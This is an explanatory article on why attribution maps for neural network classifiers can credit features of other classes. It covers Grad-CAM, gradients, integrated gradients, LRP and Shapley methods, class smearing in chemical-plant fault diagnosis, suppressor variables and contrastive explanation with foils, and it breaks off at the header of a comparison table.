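# Class-sensitivity of attribution methods: why the explanation of a predicted class can highlight features of other classes

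## What an attribution map explains

An attribution map scores each input variable or pixel of a neural network by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Researchers and engineers use these maps to check what a classifier relied on, such as the part of a scan behind a diagnosis or the sensor behind an alarm. People expect the map for one class to mark the evidence for that class, but some maps highlight features of other classes.

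In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed separate maps for a dog (a boxer) and a cat in the same photograph. One method they tried, guided backpropagation, traces a class's score back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Its map for "boxer" looks almost the same as its map for "tiger cat", so the dog map highlights the cat. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeats the comparison with a bull mastiff and a tiger cat. A smoothed gradient map separates the classes better there, but its map for "cat" still highlights both animals.

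The other case is fault diagnosis in a chemical plant. In *ABIGX*, Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard benchmark with 33 variables and 14 types of fault. Fault 6 has two root variables, the measurement XMEAS(1) and the valve setting XMV(3). The gradient map for fault 6 did not highlight XMV(3), so an engineer who relied on it would have had no reason to check the valve. Zhuo and colleagues also describe an error they call fault class smearing, in which the explanation of a fault 6 alarm includes a sensor associated with another fault.

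Class-insensitivity and class smearing are different failures. Class-insensitivity means that the map hardly changes from one explained class to another. Class smearing means that credit for the explained class falls on variables whose changes mark other classes. One can occur without the other. For example, the maps for two faults may look very different even though each credits some wrong sensors. The failures are not confined to old methods. Selvaraju and colleagues presented their method, Grad-CAM, as able to distinguish the dog from the cat, but *CASE* (2025) shows images on which Grad-CAM gives nearly identical maps for the network's top two classes.

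### The number being explained

A classifier takes an input $x$ and gives each class $c$ a raw score $S_c(x)$, the logit of that class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq c} e^{S_j - S_c}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second form of the formula contains only differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities. A class can therefore gain probability when its own logit rises or when the logits of other classes fall.

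An attribution method explains a single number, the target score, which may be a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits. Zhuo and colleagues explain the logit of the true class. In the image experiments of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain the output of the highest-scoring class, and they define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit for generating artificial images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. Their attempts to optimise the probability gave visually poor results. In the tutorial *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) use one symbol for either the logit or the probability, as the formulas below do with $S_c$.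 This makes formulas easier to write, but it means that two maps labelled "dog" may explain different numbers.

### How the methods compute a map

**Gradient.** The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues scores each pixel by how fast the target score changes when the pixel changes slightly:

$$M_i^c = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

These derivatives serve as the explanation because they are the weights of a linear function that approximates the network near the given image. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels. The class affects the map only through the choice of output to differentiate.

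A gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, not how much each variable contributed to the score. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of someone's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is much larger for the second investment (10) than for the first (1.05). But if the person puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

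An amount supplied has to be measured from a starting point, which in this example is an investment of zero. This starting point is called the baseline, the reference input from which a method measures each variable's contribution. It is often a black picture for images, and for an industrial plant it may be a sample from normal operation, as in the integrated gradients that Zhuo and colleagues computed. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the choice of baseline has a big effect on the explanation.

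**Input times gradient.** This method multiplies each derivative by the value of the variable:

$$R_i^c = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret the product of the derivative and the input $x_i$ as a first-order estimate of the change in the output when the input goes to zero, so zero is the implicit baseline. Only the derivative depends on the class, since $x_i$ is the same for every class.

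**Integrated gradients.** A gradient can vanish at the input although the variable mattered on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond $x=1$, and the gradient at the input is therefore zero. Their remedy averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

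$$IG_i^c = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the variable gets $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole rise. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral to within 5%. The gradient at every point on the line depends on the class being explained, but the line and the factor $x_i - x'_i$ do not.

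**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced this method, LRP for short, which splits the target score among the units of the network layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A common version of the rule is

$$\rho_i = \sum_j \rho_j\,\frac{q_{ij}}{t_j + \epsilon_j}$$

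Here $\rho_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$, and the sum runs over the units $j$ of the next layer. $q_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $t_j$ is the sum of these products over all inputs of unit $j$, plus that unit's constant term. The small number $\epsilon_j$, which has the same sign as $t_j$, prevents division by zero. Each unit thus passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The choice of class affects only the starting relevances, which are the chosen class's output for its own unit and zero for all other output units. *What is relevant in a text document?* runs the procedure separately for every possible class, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax first, so that the logit is the target score. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks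 whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, this rule gives the same result as input times gradient when $\epsilon_j$ is negligible.

**Grad-CAM.** Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, each of which produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, gives each a weight, and adds them up:

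$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the gradient of the logit averaged over the $Z$ cells of the grid. For the image networks VGG and AlexNet, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, which the method stretches over the image. Only the weights depend on the class, since all classes share the same feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the final ReLU because regions with negative values probably belong to other categories, and they report that without it the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class.

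**Removal-based methods.** Instead of following gradients, one can take a variable away and see what happens to the target score. The simplest version is occlusion, which replaces one variable or patch at a time with zero or with grey:

$$R_i^c = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, and describes each by three choices: how to remove a variable, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to condense the results into scores. Methods can remove a variable by setting it to zero, blurring it, or averaging the model's output over replacement values drawn from data. To condense the results, the widely used method LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs for many partly masked inputs. The class enters through the second choice, because for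 a classifier with several classes these methods usually observe only the output for the class of interest.

Occlusion of single variables can miss their joint effects. If either of two sensors is enough to trigger an alarm, removing one of them changes nothing and both score zero. The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory on which the popular SHAP methods rest, deals with this by adding the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each brings:

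$$\phi_i^c = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v_c(T\cup\{i\}) - v_c(T)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ variables, and $v_c(T)$ is the target score for class $c$ when only the variables in $T$ are present. The class affects the attribution through $v_c$. With 10,000 pixels, there are too many orders ($n!$) to go through, so practical versions approximate the average.

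These methods can disagree even with the same target score and baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the whole result, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each variable one half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. For a linear classifier $S_c = \sum_i w_{ci}x_i + b_c$, with the logit as the target score and a baseline of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP (with a negligible $\epsilon_j$), occlusion and the Shapley value all give variable $i$ the score $w_{ci}x_i$. A linear classifier is therefore a good place to study what goes wrong between classes, because the choice among these five methods doesn't affect the result.

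### Signed and absolute scores

Most of these scores can be positive or negative. Attribution maps usually show variables that raise the target score in red and those that lower it in blue, a convention Ancona and colleagues follow. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the same colours for LRP maps of tissue images, where red pixels are evidence for the class and blue pixels are evidence against it.

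The meaning of an attribution's sign depends on the method. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) examines a network that finds blood vessels in three-dimensional scans. A positive gradient there means that a higher value at that point would push the output towards "vessel", and a negative gradient means that it would push the output towards "background". Input times gradient and integrated gradients instead measure the contribution of the variable's actual value relative to the baseline, so their sign can differ from the gradient's. For example, if a rise in some temperature lowers the logit of fault 6, and the temperature has fallen below its normal level, the gradient is negative, but the temperature's contribution to the logit is positive when the baseline is normal operation.

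Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value, which drops the sign. That is reasonable for their purpose, finding which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, but it misleads a reader who takes a bright pixel as support for the class. Suppose the logit for "dog" is $2d - 1.5k$, where $d$ measures dog-like features in the image and $k$ cat-like ones, and both equal 1. The signed contributions are $+2$ and $-1.5$, and the logit is 0.5. A map of absolute values shows 2 and 1.5, so the cat appears three quarters as bright as the dog in a map labelled "dog", even though the cat is evidence against that class and removing it would raise the dog logit from 0.5 to 2. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides the difference between evidence for and against a class.

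The ReLU in Grad-CAM avoids that confusion by setting negative regions to zero, but a region that counts against "dog" then looks the same as an irrelevant one. Removal-based methods can have a similar problem. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) tests one of them on a grid of cells, some containing a dog and others a cat. Since the softmax probabilities must sum to one, the dog probability drops whenever a certain cat cell is visible, and that cell gets a low score in the dog map. Neutral cells, which contain neither animal, are more likely to get undeserved credit, because the method spreads the credit for the dog over everything visible at the time.

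Keeping the sign solves only part of the problem. The blood-vessel network has two classes, so evidence against "vessel" is evidence for "background". With three or more classes, a blue region in the dog map lowers the score for "dog", but the map does not show which of the other classes the region supports.

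## Why a classifier gives weight to variables that mark other classes

A blue region in the dog map may mark a cat because the classifier has to separate dogs from cats as well as from everything else. Zhuo and colleagues attribute class smearing to this requirement. A fault classifier must distinguish each fault from normal operation and from every other fault. They argue that when the classifier scores fault 1, it gives weight to a sensor that only fault 2 disturbs, because that sensor helps tell the two faults apart. They call such weights inevitable in fault classification and derive their size for a toy dataset.

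### Faults that each shift one sensor

The toy dataset has $M$ sensors and $N$ types of fault, with $N$ smaller than $M$. In normal operation, every reading is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Fault $y$ raises the mean of sensor $y$ to $f$ and does not affect the other sensors. The correct explanation of an alarm for fault $y$ therefore highlights only sensor $y$.

Zhuo and colleagues fit a linear classifier to these data, with one weight vector per class. They use Fisher's discriminant, a classical criterion that looks for the direction in which class means lie far apart relative to the spread within the classes. In their version, the weight vector for class $y$ is

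$$\mathbf{w}_y = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} \frac{\big(\mathbf{w}^T(\mu_y - \bar\mu)\big)^2}{\mathbf{w}^T\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}, \qquad \sum_i |w_i| = 1$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the mean reading in class $y$, $\bar\mu$ is the average of all $N+1$ class means (the faults and normal operation), and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix that describes the spread. The solution is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_y - \bar\mu)$, which for a fault class gives

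$$w_{y,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N}{2N-1} & \text{for the fault's own sensor} \\[2mm] -\dfrac{1}{2N-1} & \text{for the sensor of any other fault} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{for sensors that no fault disturbs}\end{cases}$$

The stray weights thus go only to sensors that mark other classes. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so a gradient map for fault $y$ shows exactly these numbers. Zhuo and colleagues define the degree of smearing as the total magnitude on the irrelevant sensors divided by the magnitude on the right one:

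$$\frac{(N-1)\cdot\frac{1}{2N-1}}{\frac{N}{2N-1}} = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 10 types of fault, the weights are $10/19$ and $-1/19$. The degree is 0.9, which means the nine irrelevant sensors together receive 90% as much absolute weight as the sensor at fault. The degree is zero with a single type of fault and approaches 1 as the number of types grows.

This is less serious than it sounds, because each stray weight is only a tenth of the correct one, so an engineer who checked the top-ranked sensor would find the fault. The stray weights are also all negative, so a raised reading on sensor 2 lowers the score for fault 1. The degree of smearing does not take these signs into account. The toy result also does not explain why the gradient map missed the valve XMV(3) in fault 6, since that classifier was a nonlinear network and the map left out a root variable.

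The proof contains two slips, but neither changes the ratio of $N$ to $-1$. First, it gives the difference between the mean of class $y$ and the average class mean as $f$ for sensor $y$ and $-f/N$ for the sensors of other faults. The average is actually $f/(N+1)$ on each of these sensors, so the differences are $Nf/(N+1)$ and $-f/(N+1)$. Both pairs have this ratio, and the normalisation removes any common factor. Second, the proof describes the inverse covariance as a matrix whose elements are all equal. Multiplying by such a matrix would give every sensor the same weight. For independent sensors with equal variance, the covariance is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so multiplying by its inverse does not change the ratio.

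The ratio depends on how one measures the spread. Zhuo and colleagues describe $\Sigma$ as the sum of the covariances within each class, which gives a ratio of $N$ to $-1$. But their formula for $\Sigma$ takes deviations from the overall mean, so it also includes the distances between classes in the spread. With three faults, $f=4$, $\sigma=1$ and the same number of samples in each class, that formula would give 7 to $-1$ instead of 3 to $-1$.

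### A three-fault example

The source of the stray weights is easier to see in a smaller example, which is not from the ABIGX paper. It has three sensors and four equally likely classes: normal operation and faults 1, 2 and 3. Each sensor has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. In normal operation all means are 0, and fault $k$ shifts the mean of sensor $k$ to 4.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier for these data. Up to a constant, the log of the probability density of a reading $x$ in a class with mean $\mu$ is

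$$-\tfrac12\|x-\mu\|^2 = -\tfrac12\|x\|^2 + \mu\cdot x - \tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$$

The term $-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is a set of very simple logits:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_k = 4x_k - 8 \quad (k = 1,2,3)$$

These logits yield the exact probability of each class given the reading, so no classifier can do better. The logit of fault 1 depends only on sensor 1. The classifier still uses sensor 2 to tell fault 1 from fault 2, but only through the logit of fault 2. An optimal classifier therefore need not give weight to the sensors of other faults in the logit of the explained fault.

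The average of the four logits is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 6$. Subtracting this average from each logit gives the right-hand column below.

| Class | Logit | Logit minus the average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0$ | $-x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + 6$ |
| Fault 1 | $4x_1 - 8$ | $3x_1 - x_2 - x_3 - 2$ |
| Fault 2 | $4x_2 - 8$ | $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 - 2$ |
| Fault 3 | $4x_3 - 8$ | $-x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2$ |

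Both columns describe the same classifier, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the weights for fault 1 in the right-hand column are 3, $-1$ and $-1$. Scaling them so that their magnitudes sum to one gives $3/5$, $-1/5$ and $-1/5$, which matches the formula of Zhuo and colleagues for $N=3$. The degree of smearing is 0 in the middle column and $2/3$ in the right-hand column.

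Suppose the sensors read $(4, 1, 0)$, a typical fault 1 with some noise on sensor 2. Both sets of logits give fault 1 a probability of 0.9997. With a baseline of zero, the sensors contribute 16, 0 and 0 to fault 1's original logit, and 12, $-1$ and 0 to its logit with the average subtracted.

The two attributions explain different quantities. Since the logit of normal operation is zero, the original logit of fault 1 is also its lead over normal operation, which sensor 2 does not affect. In the other version, the logit is the lead of fault 1 over the average of the four classes. That average includes faults 2 and 3, so their sensors affect the result. In this toy example, class smearing comes from comparing fault 1 with the average class. Fisher's criterion includes this comparison by definition, because its numerator measures how far the mean of class $y$ lies from $\bar\mu$. The weight on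 sensor 2 is an error only if the goal is to find what separates fault 1 from normal operation.

The example is deliberately simple. Each fault has its own sensor, and the noise is independent across sensors. Readings from real sensors tend to be correlated, and attribution methods can then give high scores to the wrong variable for reasons unrelated to other classes.

### Fault smearing in contribution plots

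The term "fault class smearing" adapts an older one from process monitoring. Plants rarely have enough recorded faults to train a classifier, so engineers often train a model on normal operation alone and raise an alarm when new readings do not fit it. A common choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the readings into a few components that capture how the sensors usually vary together, then converts these components back into predicted readings. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and an alarm sounds when its squared length exceeds a limit. A contribution plot shows each sensor's contribution to this squared length, usually the square of that sensor's residual.

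Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, fitted a two-component model to 45 normal runs of an industrial batch process, using two temperatures and a pressure that were highly correlated. They then simulated a run in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through, while the second temperature stayed exactly on target. The second temperature still got large residuals, and there were residuals even from before the jump, when nothing was wrong. Computing the residuals as the run unfolded, instead of all at once afterwards, stopped the fault from affecting residuals at other times, but not the residuals of other variables.

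The algebra is short. The residual is $\tilde x = \tilde C x$, where the matrix $\tilde C$ removes everything that the components can represent. If only sensor $j$ deviates, by an amount $f$, then sensor $i$ contributes

$$(\tilde c_{ij}\, f)^2$$

which is zero only if the matrix element $\tilde c_{ij}$ is zero. Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, used this formula to show that a healthy sensor can come out on top however large the fault. Their case has three sensors and a single residual direction. With the direction $(6, 3, 2)/7$, for instance, a fault in sensor 3 alone produces contributions in the ratio 36 to 9 to 4. Sensor 1, which is working perfectly, gets 73% of the total and the broken sensor 8%.

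Alcala and Qin proposed scoring each sensor by the most that the squared residual can fall when only that sensor's reading is adjusted. These reconstruction-based contributions smear too, but they never rank a single faulty sensor below a healthy one if the other readings are at their normal means. They can still tie, as in the case with direction $(6, 3, 2)/7$, where all three sensors get the same score. In simulations with six sensors and random noise, the new scores identified the faulty sensor in 90.9% of the faults that the squared residual had detected, compared with 78.3% for ordinary contributions.

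The guarantee fails when more than one sensor is faulty. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, attribute the smearing to compression and expansion, which mix faulty readings with healthy ones. Correlated sensors have similar weights in the components, so the mixing tends to grow with correlation, and it also depends on how many components the engineer keeps. When the researchers simulated two simultaneous sensor faults, squared residuals identified the right sensors in at most 7% of cases. Looking for the readings furthest from their normal values worked better than any of the contribution methods.

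Fault smearing does not depend on having more than one type of fault, because the PCA model is trained without fault data. The model produces one alarm score for all faults, and the sensors affect each other's contributions because they share the weights of the projection. A classifier, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, has a separate weight vector for each class. In their toy example, the classifier gives weight to sensors that mark other faults even though the sensors are independent, and this class smearing disappears when only one type of fault exists. The right sensor always has the largest weight for its fault in that example, whereas an ordinary contribution plot can lead an engineer to the wrong sensor.

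### Suppressor variables

A classifier can also give weight to a variable because it helps to clean up another one. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a brain recording with two channels. Channel 1 contains the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 contains only the disturbance:

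$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The best linear classifier subtracts channel 2 ($x_2$) from channel 1, with weights 1 and $-1$. A reader who interprets the weights as importance would conclude that both channels carry the signal, but channel 2 carries none of it. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor because it helps the model suppress noise.

The suppressor's weight can even be the larger of the two. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have means of $1.5$ and $-1.5$ in channel 1 and the same mean in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 alone has a correlation of 0.04. The optimal combination has a correlation of 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to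 choose where to cut, and who might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large the effect is for a similar pair of variables. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the optimal weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

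The weight on the suppressor is zero when the noise is uncorrelated, and it exceeds the weight on the informative variable when $|c|\,s_1 > s_2$. Wilming and colleagues then derived the attributions that various methods produce for this classifier. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. The methods that assign it none all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. Using those statistics is not enough, however, because a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still assigns importance to the suppressor.

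These results concern a linear model with two variables, but the same thing happens in larger problems. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods performed poorly on a benchmark in which the informative variables were known. In images, a correlated background is enough to create suppressors. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes synthetic images in which smoothing the background noise correlates pixels outside the object with pixels inside it, so a classifier can use the outside pixels to subtract noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts for age, and an attribution map may then present age as a reason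 for the diagnosis.

The model is right to give such variables weight. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes and carbohydrates are independent, and both raise the reading. Once the glucose value is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it accounts for some of the sugar. Carbohydrates therefore count as evidence against diabetes in the Shapley values. This is a correct way to interpret the test result, but it does not mean that eating a rich breakfast protects against diabetes.

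The breakfast resembles the negative weights in the three-fault example, where a raised sensor 2 counted against fault 1. To separate the two effects, change the example so that the noise in sensors 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both respond to the temperature of the room. With the logit of normal operation still at zero, the best logit for fault 1 becomes

$$S_1 = \tfrac{16}{3}\big(x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 2\big)$$

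When noise raises the reading of sensor 2, about half of that rise also appears in sensor 1, and the classifier subtracts it. Sensor 2 now has a negative weight even in the comparison with normal operation, and would have it even if fault 2 did not exist. In the original example, where the noise was independent, sensor 2 has no weight in that comparison. Changing the comparison can therefore remove class smearing, but not the weight a variable has because it cancels noise.

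Whether sensor 2 counts as a suppressor depends on the definition. Wilming and colleagues use the term only for variables that are statistically independent of the target, which excludes sensor 2 because it marks fault 2 and so depends on the class label. Martin and Haufe note that older definitions partly contradict each other, and they adopt a broader one that also includes informative variables. Under their definition, a suppressor is connected to the target through a third variable that both influence, as breakfast is connected to diabetes through glucose. Sensor 2 qualifies because the noise it shares with sensor 1 affects the same reading as fault 1. One variable can therefore be a suppressor for one fault and the main evidence for another, and a map of the weights does not show which role a weight reflects.

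Suppressors also call for a different remedy. Haufe and colleagues (2013) replace the weights with an activation pattern, which for a single output is proportional to the covariance between each variable and that output. In their example with weights of 1 and 2, the pattern is correctly 1 and 0. Martin and Haufe stress a limitation of remedies that relate each variable to the target separately, which is that they can miss variables that matter only in combination. For instance, if a fault occurs exactly when two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, neither position alone gives any information about the fault.

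A covariance pattern corrects for suppressors, but it does not remove class smearing, and it can introduce smearing when computed for one logit alone. In the original three-fault example, the logit of fault 1 has weights of 4, 0 and 0 on the three sensors, but its covariances with them over all four classes are 16, $-4$ and $-4$. Only one fault occurs at a time, so a high reading on sensor 2 usually goes with a normal reading on sensor 1, and the two sensors are negatively correlated across the classes. The general formula of Haufe and colleagues corrects for this correlation when applied to all three fault logits jointly, and gives sensor 2 a value of zero for fault 1.

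## Which alternative is the class compared with?

Zhuo and colleagues treat the weight on another fault's sensor as a source of incorrect contributions and expect a good explanation to reduce its effect. Their view rests on the general claim that a map for class A is wrong if it credits a variable that marks class B. One could defend this claim on three grounds. First, the user may only want to know why the classifier chose A rather than "normal", and B's variable has no bearing on that. Second, the classifier may not use B's variable when it chooses A. Third, B's variable is at its normal level in a typical case of A, and one could say that the absence of a symptom is not evidence.

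Zhuo and colleagues rely on the point about normal operation. They could not argue that the classifier ignores B's variable, because they say the weights on other faults' sensors are inevitable.

### A normal reading as evidence

In the three-fault example, the classifier does use sensor 2 to choose fault 1, through the logit of fault 2. If the reading changes from $(4,0,0)$ to $(4,4,0)$, the probability of fault 1 drops from 0.9997 to 0.50, because fault 2 is now just as likely.

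The normal reading on sensor 2 is also evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Under fault 1 the mean of sensor 2 is 0, and under fault 2 it is 4. The log of the ratio between the two probability densities at a reading of 0 is

$$\tfrac12(0-4)^2 - \tfrac12(0-0)^2 = 8$$

This reading therefore multiplies the odds of fault 1 against fault 2 by $e^8$, or about 3,000. The raised reading on sensor 1 contributes another 8, so $S_1 - S_2 = 16$. But sensor 2 contributes nothing to the comparison between fault 1 and normal operation, because its mean is 0 in both, and a missing signal is evidence only against an alternative that would have produced it.

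Doctors can rule out a disease because a symptom is missing. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) proposes explanations that list such absences next to the features that are present. It uses the term "pertinent negative", borrowed from medicine and criminology, for a factor whose absence is necessary for a classification. In its medical example, the pertinent negatives are sputum and chills.

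In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a negative connection to a detector of the concept and a positive signal from somewhere else. For example, a neuron for "Irish setter" might respond to setter features and be inhibited by a spaniel's snout. Hesse and colleagues report that image classifiers trained on ImageNet use absences, and that absences matter most when the classes differ only subtly.

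An ordinary map can hardly show this, because a photograph of a setter contains no spaniel features to mark. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the setter map on images of other classes and look for negative scores. The same method works in the three-fault example. With a baseline of zero, the score for fault 1 over fault 2 at a typical fault 2 reading, $(0,4,0)$, gives sensor 2 a contribution of $-16$. Maps from real networks are noisy, and Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score does not by itself prove that the network encodes an absence.

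### Fact and foil

Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?". The alternative is called the foil, and a cause that explains an event relative to one foil may not explain it relative to another. If Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why he won rather than a competitor who took none, but not why he won rather than a competitor who also took them.

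Lipton holds that an answer must cite a cause that made the difference, often a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Lipton rejects the simpler account that it is enough to explain the event and add that it ruled out the foil. If that were enough, any explanation of why Johnson beat one runner would also explain why Johnson beat each of the others. It is the same mistake to read the map of a single class as the reason the classifier rejected some other class.

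People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research in philosophy and psychology and concludes that people are good at inferring it, for instance from tone or from what the questioner expected. This is harder for a computer that receives only the question "why X?". It could treat the question as "why X rather than not X?", but Miller cites an argument by Lipton that a full answer would then have to list every cause of X. A specific foil makes the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled an insect "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the insect has six legs, without mentioning its eyes, wings or stinger.

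Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation needs a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, usually out of curiosity, and that these questions call for an unbroken causal history instead of a contrast. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes the wider dispute and presents the view that it is merely linguistic. The dispute matters less for classifiers, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probability of a class is always relative to the other classes.

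### Normal operation or the other classes

Zhuo and colleagues say that an explanation of a fault classifier should identify the variables that made the model predict a fault rather than normal operation, and that why it did not predict some other fault is "not considered". By contrast, Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people who ask why a classifier chose a class implicitly ask why it did not choose the others, citing Lipton and Miller in support. They therefore include all the other classes in the comparison and give more weight to those to which the model assigns higher probability.

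Lipton's closing example fits Zhuo and colleagues better. A car is belching black smoke, and its owner receives a complete list of the causes. Many of these causes also keep the engine running, so removing one might just stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking "rather than running normally" would help the owner more. Miller suggests that abnormality can help identify an unstated foil. This also favours normal operation as the foil, since a plant operator expects the plant to run normally.

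But once the operator knows something is wrong and has to choose between a repair for fault 1 and a repair for fault 2, the useful foil is fault 2. A map that leaves out sensor 2 by design cannot help with that choice. Image classification usually has no normal class to serve as the foil for a class such as spoonbill, so the foil has to come from the other classes or from the user.

Wang and Wang's question, "Why not any of the others?", is also broader than the kind Lipton recommends. It is close to "why X rather than not X?", and Lipton argues that a specific foil makes an indeterminate question answerable. Weighting the likely classes more heavily narrows the question, but the foil then depends on the model and may not be the one the user had in mind.

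In practice, the effect of the foil depends on how similar it is to the predicted class. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, adapted Grad-CAM to take a foil. For a spoonbill, the ordinary map marks the body, while the map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" marks the neck, which is long and S-shaped in flamingos. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they computed maps for all 999 other ImageNet classes. Most were the same, because the dog's face distinguishes it from both a golf ball and a minibus. With a boxer, a similar breed, as the foil, the map marked the snout. These are illustrations on a few images, but they agree with Lipton's condition, quoted by Miller, that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories.

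### The comparison enters twice

An attribution map depends on the foil, which enters through the target score, and also on the baseline input with which the actual input is compared. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that attributions based on Shapley values explain the output for one input in contrast to the outputs for one or more reference inputs. Several popular methods produce different attributions because they use different references, even when the Shapley values are computed exactly.

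The table gives four explanations of the same reading, $(4,0,0)$. Both target scores are linear, so each sensor contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline.

| Target score | Baseline: normal operation $(0,0,0)$ | Baseline: typical fault 2 $(0,4,0)$ |
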